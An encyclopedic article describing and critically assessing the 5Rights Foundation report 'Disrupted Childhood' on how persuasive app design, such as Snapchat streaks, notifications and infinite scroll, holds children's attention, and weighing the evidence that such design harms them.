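# Disrupted Childhood: the 5Rights Foundation's report on persuasive design and children

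## What the report is and the ideas it builds on

*Disrupted Childhood: The Cost of Persuasive Design* is a report by the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights in the digital world. The first edition came out on 15 June 2018 and the second in April 2023. *Disrupted Childhood* argues that the companies behind popular apps, games and social networks use behavioural science to keep children on their services, because longer use brings in more money, and that children lose sleep, wellbeing and some of their freedom to choose as a result. The report uses existing findings from psychology, neuroscience and consumer protection to argue for changing how companies design digital products, and includes no new experiments.

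### Who wrote it and why

5Rights began as a campaign in 2012 and became a foundation in 2018. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Our story*, it has never accepted money from technology companies; its funders include philanthropies such as the Oak Foundation and Omidyar. Its founder, Beeban Kidron, directed films including *Bridget Jones: The Edge of Reason* before she entered the House of Lords in 2012 as a member without party allegiance. According to LSE's *Baroness Kidron*, she came to the subject through her documentary *In Real Life*. She chaired 5Rights until June 2025, when Sir Peter Wanless, a former head of the child protection charity NSPCC, succeeded her.

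In 2013 Kidron published a short manifesto, the 5Rights Framework. 5Rights Foundation's *Our Story* lists the original five as the rights to remove, to know, to be safe and supported, to use digital services in an informed and conscious way, and to become digitally literate. The right to informed and conscious use contains an early form of the idea behind *Disrupted Childhood*, since a child can hardly use a service consciously if its design works on habits she does not notice.

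A more direct forerunner appeared in December 2017. *Digital Childhood*, led by the child psychologist Angharad Rudkin and convened by Kidron, examined childhood by age band and called for design standards to match each stage, as University of Southampton's *Campaigners and academics call for a digital environment 'fit for childhood'* (2017) describes. Five of its authors, including Kidron and Rudkin, also worked on the 2018 report, and the 2023 edition still cites *Digital Childhood* for its claims about the ages at which children are most sensitive to rewards and to their peers.

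The push to write about design in particular came from a conversation between Kidron and Jenny Afia, a lawyer at Schillings, the London law firm that supported the report. They were discussing whether the methods companies use to hold users' attention were lawful, and they decided that more parents ought to know about those methods. This account comes from a first-person article in *City AM* of 19 June 2018, evidently by Afia, which Schillings has republished.

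*Disrupted Childhood* (2018) credits Kidron, Alexandra Evans and Afia as its authors. The contributors include Rudkin, the forensic psychologist Joanna Adler, the psychiatrist Henrietta Bowden-Jones, who specialises in behavioural addictions, and Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist who later became a prominent sceptic of broad claims about screen harm. Przybylski supplied material but did not necessarily endorse every conclusion. The Young Scot 5Rights Youth Leadership Group also contributed. A related body, the Young Scot 5Rights Youth Commission, surveyed more than 1,675 people aged 18 or under in Scotland. The Herald reported that 69 per cent believed companies had designed some technology to be addictive, though this does not establish what the designers intended.

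### Conditioning, prompts and nudges

The first edition was already based on behavioural science. In 2018, the advocacy group Children and Media Australia quoted its line about technology that "leverages and reinforces human instinct in order to trigger habits and behaviours". 5Rights Foundation's *Disrupted Childhood* (2023) gives a fuller history of the ideas behind that line, starting with the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Dogs salivate when food arrives. Pavlov rang a bell whenever he fed his dogs, and in time the bell alone made them salivate. Psychologists call this classical conditioning: a signal that meant nothing comes to trigger the same response as something that matters, because the two have arrived together. The dog does nothing to earn the food. The nearest equivalent on a phone is a buzz that has come with so many friends' messages that it creates expectation by itself.

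The report's account of variable rewards (rewards that arrive unpredictably, such as likes on a post) depends on a result from the American psychologists B.F. Skinner and Charles Ferster. They studied operant conditioning, in which an animal's own action brings the reward. For example, a pigeon that gets grain for pecking a disc pecks it again. Skinner and Ferster varied the rule for which pecks bring grain, which they called a schedule of reinforcement. On a fixed-ratio schedule, every tenth peck might bring grain. On a variable-ratio schedule, one peck in ten might bring grain on average, but the pigeon cannot tell which. In the simplest version, each peck has a one-in-ten chance regardless of what came before, so a run of unrewarded pecks gives the pigeon no reason to stop. Pigeons on variable-ratio schedules peck fast, pause little, and continue long after the grain has run out.

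Operant conditioning can work through reward alone, as when pigeons learn to peck for grain, but *Disrupted Childhood* says it needs both reward and punishment to be effective. The mistake matters a little because many of the features that worry 5Rights offer small rewards without any punishment, though losing a long streak of daily messages comes close to one.

The report also draws on the work of Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist who recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Once a monkey had learned that a light or a sound predicted juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice. 5Rights credits Schultz with concluding that reward signals are powerful enough to constrain free will, but gives no reference. Wright (2018), in *The talking cigarette packet in your pocket*, does quote him comparing dopamine neurons to "little devils in our brain". But his recordings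 from monkeys are far from showing what a twelve-year-old can resist.

BJ Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University, set up a laboratory in the late 1990s to study how computers can persuade people, which he called persuasive technology. In 2009 he published the Fogg Behavior Model, under which a person does something only when they have enough motivation, enough ability and a prompt to act, all at the same moment. Fogg first called the prompt a "trigger". He now shortens the model to B = MAP (behavior, motivation, ability, prompt), which is a mnemonic and not an equation to calculate with. Motivation and ability can make up for each other, since people will do a hard thing that they badly want to do or a trivial thing that they barely care about, but neither can make up for a missing prompt.

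A ringing phone shows how motivation, ability and a prompt work together. Someone who wants to talk to the caller and has the phone to hand will answer it. If the phone is at the other end of the house, answering is harder, and they will run for it only if the call is important. If the ringer is off, they won't answer however much they want to talk, because nothing prompts them to. Ease and timing are often simpler for a designer to change than desire, which is why one-tap replies and notifications are so attractive.

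5Rights presents Fogg's model as a way to build software that rewards or punishes behaviour, but that description fits Skinner's ideas better. A reward follows an act and affects whether the person repeats it, while Fogg's three conditions concern whether the act happens at all. The report's argument depends on both ideas, because a prompt brings the child back to the app and an unpredictable reward makes the next prompt harder to ignore.

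5Rights acknowledges that Fogg had benign uses in mind, such as programmes to help people stop smoking. It still calls his laboratory a "hothouse" for Silicon Valley. The alumni it names include Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and Tristan Harris, who worked on design ethics at Google and then became one of the industry's best-known critics. The list is decent evidence that Fogg's ideas reached the companies, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone built a given feature from his model.

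Nudge theory came from behavioural economics. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised it in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the way a setting presents options its "choice architecture". A nudge is any part of that architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing options or significantly changing financial incentives. Moving fruit to eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning crisps is not, because a ban removes an option. David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, liked the idea and set up a Behavioural Insights Team in the Cabinet Office in 2010.

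5Rights describes all these theories as ways of manipulating instinct through rewards and punishments, which is wrong for nudges. A pre-ticked box on a sign-up form works without rewards or training, because many people leave defaults alone even on a form they have never seen before. Persuasive design therefore draws on at least two mechanisms, one that builds up through repetition and one that works immediately, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

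### Persuasive design, nudges and dark patterns

Persuasive design, a term that 5Rights credits to Fogg, is the use of behavioural science in digital products to change what users do. The definition doesn't specify a purpose, but in practice the foundation is concerned with commercial ones. 5Rights Foundation's *Persuasive Design* mentions keeping children online and getting them to give up more of their data. 5Rights states that neither persuasive design nor nudging is bad in itself. An app that suggests a break after an hour uses both, for example.

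Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that make people do things they did not mean to do, such as buying something or signing up for it. More broadly, a dark pattern is an interface design that leads users into choices against their own interests, which is why 5Rights treats dark patterns as negative by definition. No single definition is generally accepted. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a working definition that covers commercial practices that "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice", and added that the damage may be difficult or impossible to measure. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that distort choice "either purposefully or in effect", so a practice can meet the definition even if the company meant no harm.

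The same design technique can be a nudge or a dark pattern, depending on whose interest it serves. A default setting that keeps a child's location private is a nudge in her favour, while one that shares her location unless she finds the right menu is a dark pattern. The distinction works well wherever people can agree on what the child's interest is. They mostly can for privacy settings, but it is much less clear whether an extra half hour of videos that she enjoys is in her interest.

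5Rights does not keep to its own distinction. The introduction to the 2023 edition gives "dark patterns" as one of several other names for persuasive design. A long table of features, drawn partly from the OECD's classification, then runs from likes, notifications and typing bubbles to unreadable terms and accounts that users cannot delete. Just below the table, the foundation calls most of these features familiar "dark patterns". This leaves an important step in the argument undefended. A form that hides the opt-out button tricks the user, and one can object to it without measuring anything. Likes do not trick a child, who knows what they are and wants them. They may still harm her, but the definition alone cannot show that, so the claim needs evidence about their effects.

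The features all serve a business model that 5Rights, like many other critics, calls the attention economy, in which revenue depends on how long users stay and how much data they produce. A service that is free to use typically sells advertising. During longer visits, users see more advertisements and produce more data, which helps advertisers choose whom to target. 5Rights cites a 2013 study in which researchers at Cambridge University and Microsoft inferred people's political views from their likes alone with 85 per cent accuracy. From this model, the foundation derives three aims that shape design: more users, more time per user, and more interaction between users. The account fits social networks well but is less suited to video games that make their money from in-game purchases, since a player who spends heavily can be worth more than one who only plays for hours.

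### What changed between 2018 and 2023

Much of the wording that the press quoted from the first edition in the week of its publication remains in the second edition (2023). ITV News' *Children's online time should be public health issue, says report* (2018) quoted the warning about the "creativity and development of a generation", the idea that children pay for free services with "the currency of personal data", and the remark that friends view a broken streak as "an indictment of a friendship", all of which appear in the second edition. The second edition also includes the main harms listed in the PSHE Association's *Designing a child-friendly internet*, a summary of the first edition for teachers: lost sleep, low self-esteem, social aggression and strained relationships.

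Izzy Wick, the foundation's policy director and a former civil service specialist in digital service design, updated the text. The first edition predated the pandemic, the rise of TikTok and the Children's Code (the UK's statutory data protection code for online services that under-18s are likely to use). 5Rights Foundation's *Updated Disrupted Childhood* (2023) lists these as the main changes since 2018 and maintains that children had moved to different apps, but the most common features for holding their attention were the same.

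Wick's additions partly support this. One is TikTok, which picks each next video so that the child does not have to. Another is BeReal, a photo-sharing app that sends all its users one notification a day, at a different time each day, and gives them two minutes to post a picture. Both products are new, but the first edition had already criticised endless feeds and urgent alerts in 2018. The OECD's classification, by contrast, widened the subject to include online shopping practices, such as disguised advertisements and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which have more to do with money and consent than with attention. The legal material is also later than the first edition. It covers the Children's Code, the Digital Services Act of 2022, and a 2020 California privacy law that 5Rights understands to be the first statute to define dark patterns.

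The two editions also differ in purpose. The first was as much a list of demands as an analysis. It made 24 recommendations, by ITV News's count, and called persuasive design a public health issue. The second has no such list and relies more on children's rights, which a United Nations committee had by then set out for the digital environment. It ends with a general call for ethical and legal limits on technology companies.

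Some of the language became harsher between the two editions. In the 2018 conclusion, as quoted by Wright, 5Rights wrote that a digital world that used persuasion mainly for commercial ends would "fail to live up to its promise of progress". In 2023 the foundation called the digital world "a toxic environment for children and young people", although its web announcement of the new edition used the word "challenging". A claim about early habits also changed in substance. In the first edition, as quoted by Children and Media Australia, habits formed before the age of nine "take significant intervention to change". In the second, they "are unlikely to change in adulthood". This is a considerably bleaker claim, and 5Rights cites no study for it.

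## How the report says design holds children's attention

### From business goal to child

In the 2023 edition of *Disrupted Childhood*, the 5Rights Foundation describes three aims of the attention economy: more time, more users and more interaction. It links each aim to a kind of design that puts pressure on children. To get more time, companies make content more appealing and remove whatever slows people down, and children come to feel that they spend too long online and cannot easily stop. To get more users, companies build features that extend people's networks, including links between strangers and between children and adults. Once a child has a large network online, being offline feels like being left out. To get more interaction, companies encourage people to post and show the response as a number, and children change how they behave to raise it.

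5Rights attributes the spread of dark patterns partly to A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a screen to two groups of users and keeps the version that scores better. If the score is time spent, the company keeps the more absorbing screen, even if nobody on the team meant to harm children or thought about them at all. 5Rights also quotes Tristan Harris at length on competition, which he describes as a zero-sum race in which each company has to become more persuasive because its rivals do. If he is right, a well-meaning company can't do much on its own, which helps to explain why 5Rights looks to regulators.

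### Notifications

People turn automatically towards a sudden noise, movement or light. Psychologists call this the orienting reflex, and 5Rights traces it to ancestors who had to notice predators quickly. Buzzes, pings and flashes set off this reflex, so a notification gets some of a child's attention before she decides whether it matters. Jenny Afia made this argument in the 2018 article that Schillings republished.

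Snapchat's alerts do not show the text of a new message, according to *Research into gamification on Snapchat* (Mohanlal, 2026), a study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Users have to open the message to read it, and the sender can then see that they have opened it. Some of the young people in the study liked the privacy of having the text hidden, while others found it annoying.

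The reflex is much the same in everyone, but software can adjust the timing of alerts to each person. 5Rights cites Optimal Time, a tool sold by the marketing firm Leanplum. It used machine learning to predict when each user was likely to open an alert, and sent it then. If a boy usually picks up his phone at ten at night, such a tool will learn to send his alerts at ten. The evidence is Leanplum's own sales material from 2016, which shows that such tools were on the market but not that any particular children's app used one.

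Users can switch notifications off, though companies rarely make this the easy choice. 5Rights cites a review of 240 popular apps, 81 of which had more than two notification settings switched on by default. Users who turn alerts off almost always see a warning that they may miss something. The 2023 edition reproduces a screen on which Snapchat says "please", promises users that they will be able to see their Snaps and Chats, and highlights the button for agreeing. Users can still refuse, but 5Rights argues that many children face an impossible choice between constant interruption and the fear of missing out.

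### Rewards that arrive unpredictably

A child who answers a notification sometimes finds something good, but often doesn't. 5Rights argues that this uncertainty brings her back. It compares her to a gambler watching a roulette wheel slow down, excited because the result is still unknown. It attributes this excitement to the brain chemical dopamine. The psychologist Adam Alter argues that if every post brought exactly 100 likes, posting would soon become boring.

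Some video games sell variable rewards called loot boxes, packages whose contents stay hidden until the player has bought them. 5Rights reports that more than half of the 100 highest-earning mobile games contained loot boxes, and that the British market for them was worth an estimated £700 million at the end of 2019. Players often pay in an in-game currency, which makes the real price harder to see.

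Likes and loot boxes differ in who controls the reward. A game company sets the odds for each item in a loot box, much as Skinner and Ferster set the schedule for their pigeons. Likes come from other people, so no designer sets when they arrive, although a platform's ranking of posts affects how many people see them. The comparison with a gambling machine therefore fits loot boxes better. Likes must appeal in large part because friends give them.

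### Obligations to other people

Offline, most people feel they owe more to close friends than to acquaintances. 5Rights argues that apps flatten this difference by prompting users to respond to everyone. A read receipt, for example, shows the sender that a child has seen a message, so if she waits until tomorrow to answer, the delay looks deliberate. The typing bubble shows the other person that a reply is coming, so she waits for it when she might have put the phone down. A 16-year-old quoted by 5Rights described a "double notification", because Snapchat had alerted her that a friend was typing before the message arrived.

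Public counts of likes, followers and shares make it easy for children to compare themselves with others. The counts also affect what everyone sees, because platforms promote popular posts, which then collect more likes. 5Rights cites research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that some children take risks to earn approval because they know that shocking posts do well. The report also cites the case of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after viewing posts about self-harm and suicide. According to 5Rights, the coroner at her inquest said that features such as likes and comments had made harmful material considerably worse. Some of the posts had more than 10,000 likes, which made what they showed seem normal.

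Counts do not always encourage people to use an app more. Snapchat gives each user a score that rises with activity, and 5Rights quotes a 16-year-old who thought it encouraged people to use the app as much as possible. The young people Mohanlal interviewed, however, did not try to raise their scores. A very high score was embarrassing, especially for girls, because others took it to mean that the person was flirting with many people.

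Fear of missing out, or FoMO, is the worry that other people are having a good time without you. 5Rights argues that companies feed it with automatic messages about what friends, and friends of friends, are doing. Posts that disappear after a set time add a deadline. A girl who knows her friends' pictures will be gone by tomorrow has a reason to check today, even if nobody has written to her.

### Removing the places to stop

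Most websites used to have a last page, but with infinite scroll, the feed loads more material before the user reaches the end. Autoplay starts the next video automatically. Both features continue unless the user decides to stop, and 5Rights argues that many children never get as far as making that decision. Infinite scroll became standard in the early 2010s, and it became more effective as people moved from computers to phones, where they could flick a thumb instead of clicking. Some games penalize stopping by not letting players save their progress until they reach a certain point.

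Recommendation systems fill an endless feed with things each person is likely to want to watch. They learn from what the person does, including small signs such as pausing on a video or watching it twice. 5Rights cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation that found TikTok could form a detailed picture of a user's interests from 36 minutes of viewing.

Some children like having a feed choose videos for them. A 12-year-old told Ofcom that on YouTube you have to keep deciding what to watch, while on TikTok "it just comes up for you". A 16-year-old quoted by 5Rights was sometimes grateful when the phone's battery died, because that ended the scrolling. The same feature can save a child effort and be hard to leave. But an endless feed does not keep people on an app by itself. Snapchat has one too, called Spotlight, and only three of the 300 people Mohanlal surveyed blamed it for the excessive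 time they spent on the app. Most preferred the videos elsewhere.

### A worked example: the Snapchat streak

The Snapchat streak combines a prompt, a public commitment and the threat of a loss. According to 5Rights, a streak starts when two users have sent each other a Snap (a photo or video taken in the app) three days in a row. A flame and a number then appear in their chat, and the number rises by one each day they both send another. Mohanlal explains that text messages and pictures from the phone's photo library do not count, so two friends who have talked all day can still lose their streak. When time is running out, the app shows an hourglass. If either friend misses the day, the number returns to zero for both.

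Keeping a streak going takes the same effort each day, but the longer it gets, the more there is to lose. Two friends who miss a day can rebuild a 10-day streak in 10 days, but rebuilding a 300-day streak takes most of a year. One of the eight young people Mohanlal interviewed had a streak of 1,507 days, more than four years. The number brings no reward, and several interviewees called it meaningless but admitted they would be upset to lose it.

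Losing a Snapchat streak feels worse because a friend loses it too. 5Rights quotes a 13-year-old who feared "ending lifelong friendships" over one forgotten day. In the Dutch survey, 51 per cent of those with streaks said they would mind if a friend broke one. For two days after a streak ends, Snapchat lets the user restore it for €0.99, but more prominently displays a paid subscription that includes some restorations. A quarter of Mohanlal's respondents had paid at least occasionally.

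Friends "babysit" streaks for one another by sending Snaps from the account of a child who can't send them herself because she is ill, on holiday or without her phone. Shribman (2016), in *Snapchat*, described the practice among his daughter's friends two years before *Disrupted Childhood* came out, in an account that begins with her concussion. It was still going on ten years later. One of Mohanlal's interviewees had a friend who was about to leave for a bootcamp and planned to hand his phone to someone who would keep his streaks going. Others shared their login details, which gives a friend access to a private account.

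Each new streak adds another daily obligation. Mohanlal's respondents kept about 13 streaks each on average, leaving out implausibly high answers. Someone with 13 streaks must send a Snap to 13 friends every day, and each friend must send one back. BBC News' *Snapchat under scrutiny from MPs over 'addictive' streaks* reports that some users have dozens of streaks or even hundreds. Sending can be quick, because one photo of a ceiling can go to everybody at once, but watching for lapses is harder to speed up. If each of 13 friends independently forgets one day in a hundred, the chance that at least one forgets on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12 per cent. A child who wants to keep every streak would then need to remind somebody roughly every eight days.

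5Rights argues that keeping streaks going can take many hours a week, and supports this with a story from one of its workshops, where children looked up how long they had spent on Snapchat and were astonished. One boy had spent 32 hours on it in each of the previous three weeks, or more than four and a half hours a day. This anecdote covers one boy's total time on the app, so it doesn't show how much of that time he spent on streaks. One Dutch respondent said that sending a streak photo took 30 seconds.

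A better argument that streaks increase time on the phone is that they prompt children to pick it up. One respondent described worrying about streaks after 12 hours away from the phone, picking it up to save them, and then often staying on it. Of the people with streaks in Mohanlal's survey, 33 per cent thought they would spend less time on their phones if streaks did not exist, and 55 per cent disagreed. This suggests that streaks matter a good deal to a minority, but four-fifths of the sample were aged 18 to 21, so the survey provides little evidence about 12-year-olds. People are also not always good judges of what keeps them on their phones.

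Snapchat replied to the first edition in June 2018. A spokesperson told ITV News that streaks were "designed to be light-hearted and fun" and allowed friendships to deepen over time, as in real life. The company denied using design techniques to encourage compulsive or addictive behaviour. Members of Parliament took up the subject the following spring, and the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2019) lists Stephen Collins and Will Scougal as Snap's witnesses on 19 March. BBC News reported that Snap's executives said they would "revisit" streaks.

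Some young people see streaks as the company describes them. Several of Mohanlal's interviewees enjoyed having a record of how long they had kept in touch with a close friend. Others sent black screens to people they hardly spoke to. About 42 per cent of respondents would leave streaks off if Snapchat gave them the choice, but a child cannot easily stop on her own because that would end the other person's streak too. One young person did not care much about streaks but kept them up for friends who did.

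### Why children, more than adults

5Rights argues that children are less able than adults to resist features such as streaks and feeds because their executive functions, the mental skills for foreseeing consequences and controlling impulses, are still developing. A child may know that she will be tired tomorrow and still want to watch the next video. 5Rights adds that children are worse than adults at ranking competing demands and tend to respond first to the newest one, such as a notification.

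The report's developmental detail comes mostly from Kidron and Rudkin's *Digital Childhood*, which gives different reasons at different ages for why design holds children's attention. It says that three- to five-year-olds form their first digital habits before they can manage their own time. Between six and nine, random rewards and autoplay make it hard for children to stop, and for their parents to make them. *Digital Childhood* considers ten- to twelve-year-olds potentially the most vulnerable group. Many get their first phone at this age, when they care more about fitting in but still struggle to think about long-term consequences, and they do not realise that companies design apps to extend use. By 13 to 15, young people often know when they are overdoing it but cannot always stop. Their sense of wellbeing also depends heavily on their peers, which makes likes and streaks more valuable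 to them than to most adults.

5Rights fears that a child who learns at seven to respond to every buzz will keep doing so as an adult. It also cites a 2022 study of apps used by three- to five-year-olds, in which Jenny Radesky and colleagues found that only 20 per cent had no manipulative features. Apps with such features were more common among children from poorer families.

5Rights concludes that responsibility should rest with companies. Parents can set time limits, but a limit shortens a child's exposure to a design without changing the design. Some parents do not know how to use these controls, and some children have no parent to set them. Kidron and Rudkin add that children who break an agreed limit feel they have failed. 5Rights considers it unreasonable to build a service to be compulsive and then tell a child off for being preoccupied with it.

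### The costs it alleges

In *5Rights considers the impact of persuasive design*, its announcement of the first edition, the 5Rights Foundation blamed these features for "an epidemic of anxiety, sleeplessness" and damage to health, education, and family and social life. The PSHE Association's summary of that edition also mentions memory, social confidence and original thought.

The 2023 edition expands the list of harms. It links constant comparison to anxiety, low self-esteem and worse mental health, and links the need to be noticed to bullying and aggression. 5Rights argues that children end up with more but shallower relationships, and that families quarrel over devices. It also alleges that the search for approval leads some children to share sexual images of themselves. The report describes compulsive use at length but accepts that researchers dispute whether "addiction" is the right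 word. It also counts profiling as a harm, because companies collect intimate data about children who are still working out who they are, and may shape who they become.

Opportunity cost is the value of whatever a person would otherwise have done with their time. This part of the case applies even to harmless videos, since an hour spent watching them is taken from something else. 5Rights calls lost sleep one of the most publicised examples. According to survey figures it cites from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, the typical teenager has 8 hours and 39 minutes of screen time a day and spends 12 minutes of it on creative activities. A 17-year-old who loved reading told 5Rights that they could no longer read after spending an hour too long on the phone. Rudkin worries about two- to five-year-olds missing out on pretend play, through which they learn to see things as other people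 do. Sherry Turkle, a professor whom 5Rights quotes, thinks that children who never have to put up with boredom do not learn how to be alone.

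## Whether the evidence supports the report's claims of harm

*Disrupted Childhood* claims that features such as autoplay and streaks lengthen use, that long or compulsive use harms children, and that the harm is large and widespread. 5Rights Foundation makes the third claim when it writes that persuasive design affects almost all children. The three claims need different kinds of evidence because each could be true while the next is false. An app can keep a child using it for an extra hour without harming her, and a few children can be badly harmed while most are not.

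### Longer use

The companies probably hold the best evidence on whether the features lengthen use. Ravi Iyer, a social psychologist and former Meta product manager, told a House of Commons committee on 24 June 2026 that platforms run A/B tests on single features. If a company splits its users at random, a difference in use between the two groups must come from the feature. Iyer argued that autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications, streaks and algorithms that rank posts by engagement all increase use, and that companies adopt them for that reason. Whistleblowers and American court cases have revealed some internal results, but outsiders cannot check much of the rest. Iyer is also a campaigner and a long-time colleague of Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames phones for the decline in teenagers' mental health.

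An academic experiment on autoplay supports him. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) had people turn autoplay off and compared their viewing with the previous six months, using a control group to allow for other changes. Participants watched 21 fewer minutes a day on average, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between programmes grew by only about 24 seconds, so a brief chance to reconsider seems to have been enough for some people to stop. The time between sessions did not change, so autoplay seems to keep people watching once they have started without bringing them back any sooner.

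According to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, about half the participants said they would turn autoplay on again because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. Netflix programmes are much longer than the clips in a TikTok feed, so the 21 minutes are a poor guide to how much time such a feed adds to a 12-year-old's evening.

Outside researchers cannot easily remove infinite scroll from somebody else's app, but they can interrupt it. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) covered the screen with a reminder, modelled on those of TikTok and Instagram, after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling, and timed how long people carried on. *Can't Stop* (2026) interrupted people gradually. After the same 15 minutes, 3,000 spots appeared on the screen over three and a half minutes, 90 per cent of them in the last 30 seconds. Both designs measure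 how quickly people stop when interrupted, but not how much time infinite scroll adds, because everyone still has an endless feed. *Can't Stop* also has no data from the people who went on scrolling, who are some of those who matter most.

Ofcom's *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026) is based on research with 40 children aged 8 to 16 and 37 parents. It identified four categories of feature associated with children spending more time online than they wanted: impulse-activating, reward-based, dissociative (presumably those that help a child lose track of time) and social influence. Which ones mattered most depended on the child's age and the platform. The researchers never used the term "persuasive design" with participants, which made them less likely to suggest the idea to the children.

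Ofcom recruited only children who said they spent more time online than they planned or realised, and parents who shared that concern. Because all 40 children already had the problem, the study can help to explain it but cannot show how common it is. The study also had no comparison group of children who used the same features without trouble.

A trial could settle this claim by turning off one feature for a random half of a group of children and recording their total screen time for several months. Total time matters because a child who leaves YouTube earlier may open TikTok instead. Iyer would object that features work in combination, since a notification has more effect when it leads to an endless, personalised feed. Researchers could test that by adding a group with several features switched off and checking whether its screen time fell by more than the sum of the separate effects.

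### Harm from heavy use

5Rights bases its claim that heavy use harms children mainly on studies that observe children without changing what they do. One of the better ones is *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), by Orben, Przybylski, Blakemore and colleagues. It found that social media use was linked to a fall in life satisfaction the following year among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. Because the use came before the fall, this is stronger evidence than a single survey. But a girl who is losing her friends may turn to her phone first and report feeling worse later, so losing friends could explain both. The study also covered social media use in general, so it cannot show that likes, streaks or any other feature caused the fall.

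Maza, Fox, Kwon and colleagues (2023) followed 12-year-olds from American schools for three years and found a strong correlation between habitually checking social media and changes in the brain's sensitivity to social rewards and punishments. 5Rights cites this study as "beginning to show the effects of these strategies" on teenage brains. That claim goes well beyond the correlation, because children who are becoming more sensitive to approval may check their phones more often as a result. Greater sensitivity to other people's opinions is also a normal part of adolescence, so it is not in itself damage.

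On 10 June 2026, a House of Commons committee asked Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, a Cambridge psychologist and one of Orben's co-authors, what evidence there was about the effect of digital devices or social media on the adolescent brain. She answered "Almost nothing", and said that the few studies were small and correlational and that nobody had replicated them. Denis Mareschal, who studies early brain development at Birkbeck, said much the same about younger children.

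Sohn, Rees, Wildridge and colleagues (2019) reviewed and combined earlier studies, and found that about one in four young people showed signs of problematic smartphone use. These young people had higher odds of depression, anxiety, stress and poor sleep. Combining studies estimates a correlation more precisely, but it can't show whether the phone use or the other problems came first if the original studies couldn't. The measures may also overlap, since a question about whether someone's phone use upsets them will partly pick up people who are upset anyway.

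Some of the report's evidence has little to do with persuasive design. To argue that compulsive use harms children's memory, 5Rights cites an experiment in which people allowed to use Google looked up answers they already knew. But a search engine that answers a question quickly is a poor example of a product that people find hard to stop using.

Experiments that change children's habits are more informative. Dusana Dorjee, a psychologist at the University of York, told the June committee about a randomised trial in Denmark, which she considered the strongest evidence she had found. Families cut the children's screen time to less than three hours a week, and after two weeks the children had fewer emotional difficulties. This was a drastic cut. At the House of Commons hearing two weeks later, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that British eight- and nine-year-olds spend about 300 minutes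 a week online. The rest of the family cut down too, so the children may have benefited from more of their parents' attention.

Bernadka Dubicka, a child psychiatrist, told the same hearing about a small pilot in schools, led by her colleague Lisa Henderson, in which pupils' mood, attention and sleep improved after a couple of weeks without smartphones. Researchers at York are now running a large randomised trial. The Danish trial and the York pilot support the claim that heavy use does some harm. But a child who gives up her phone loses her streaks, videos and messages from friends all at once, so neither study can show whether persuasive design causes the harm.

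The evidence supports 5Rights more strongly on sleep than on other harms. Iyer accepts that experts disagree about the overall effect on mental health, which may take years to appear. He prefers to measure sleep because an experiment can find an effect on it much sooner. In one American survey he cited, 45 per cent of young people said that social media affected their sleep. Damon De Ionno, whose research company analyses TikTok records that children donate, said that 13- to 15-year-olds looked at roughly 20 per cent of their TikTok content after midnight. Blakemore, who is sceptical about the brain evidence, agrees that many young people lose sleep because they use their phones late at night. Two MPs on the committee pointed out that poor sleep has other causes, such as too little exercise. Those causes affect how much of the problem phones explain, but late-night scrolling can still do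 harm.

5Rights reports that TikTok stopped sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9pm and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10pm. Researchers could use this change to test whether late alerts reduce children's sleep. If they do, users should go to bed slightly later once they turn 16 and start getting alerts between 9pm and 10pm. The comparison would be messy, because many children have accounts with an adult's date of birth, as De Ionno finds.

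Some features could also do harm without increasing the time people spend online. Iyer said that studies inside Meta had found more negative social comparison when designs included like counts and similar features. If those studies are sound, they support 5Rights's claims better than any correlation with screen time, because they connect a design choice directly to how people feel.

To settle the claim about harm, researchers would need to remove a feature and then follow children's sleep and mood for months. They would probably have to do this for whole year groups, because a child who leaves an app on her own loses touch with friends who still use it, and that could itself make her unhappy. If use fell and the children felt no better, that would be strong evidence against 5Rights' claim.

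### Dopamine and early habits

5Rights explains the pull of likes and typing bubbles through dopamine. The child anticipates a reward, her brain releases a little dopamine, and when it fades she wants more. The supporting footnote leads, through an article in *Psychology Today*, to a 1998 review by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson. They considered whether dopamine's role in reward is pleasure, learning or "incentive salience" (roughly, making something wanted), and favoured incentive salience. Their view fits the 15-year-old who told 5Rights that she needed to be on social media all the time "even though I hate it". It fits much less well with the report's talk of "dopamine highs and lows", which suggests bursts of pleasure. The 1998 review also contains no measurements of how children respond to typing bubbles.

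At the House of Commons hearing on 10 June, the MP Kit Malthouse asked whether it was fair to infer that flashing lights give a child more dopamine, which then acts on her brain. Mareschal urged caution because most of what scientists know about how dopamine works comes from animals, and the same chemical can have different effects in a developing brain at different ages. He added that the brain also releases dopamine when a child explores something new out of curiosity, so a release of dopamine does not by itself show that an activity is harmful.

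Disrupted Childhood misinterprets the term "dose-response" when it describes the relationship between buying loot boxes and problem gambling. It explains the term as "dopamine driven", but "dose-response" means that a larger dose goes with a larger effect, whatever the mechanism. The correlation may well be real, but it could arise because people who already have a gambling problem buy more loot boxes.

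Disrupted Childhood claims, without a citation, that habits formed before the age of nine are unlikely to change in adulthood. The preceding sentence, about children answering the newest demand first, cites a business school talk by Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive. Mareschal said that different parts of the brain are most open to change at different ages and that learning continues afterwards, and Blakemore described a brain that stays highly adaptable through adolescence. Neither described a cut-off at nine. 5Rights also cites a neuroscientist on how repeated activity changes the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits become fixed for life in primary school.

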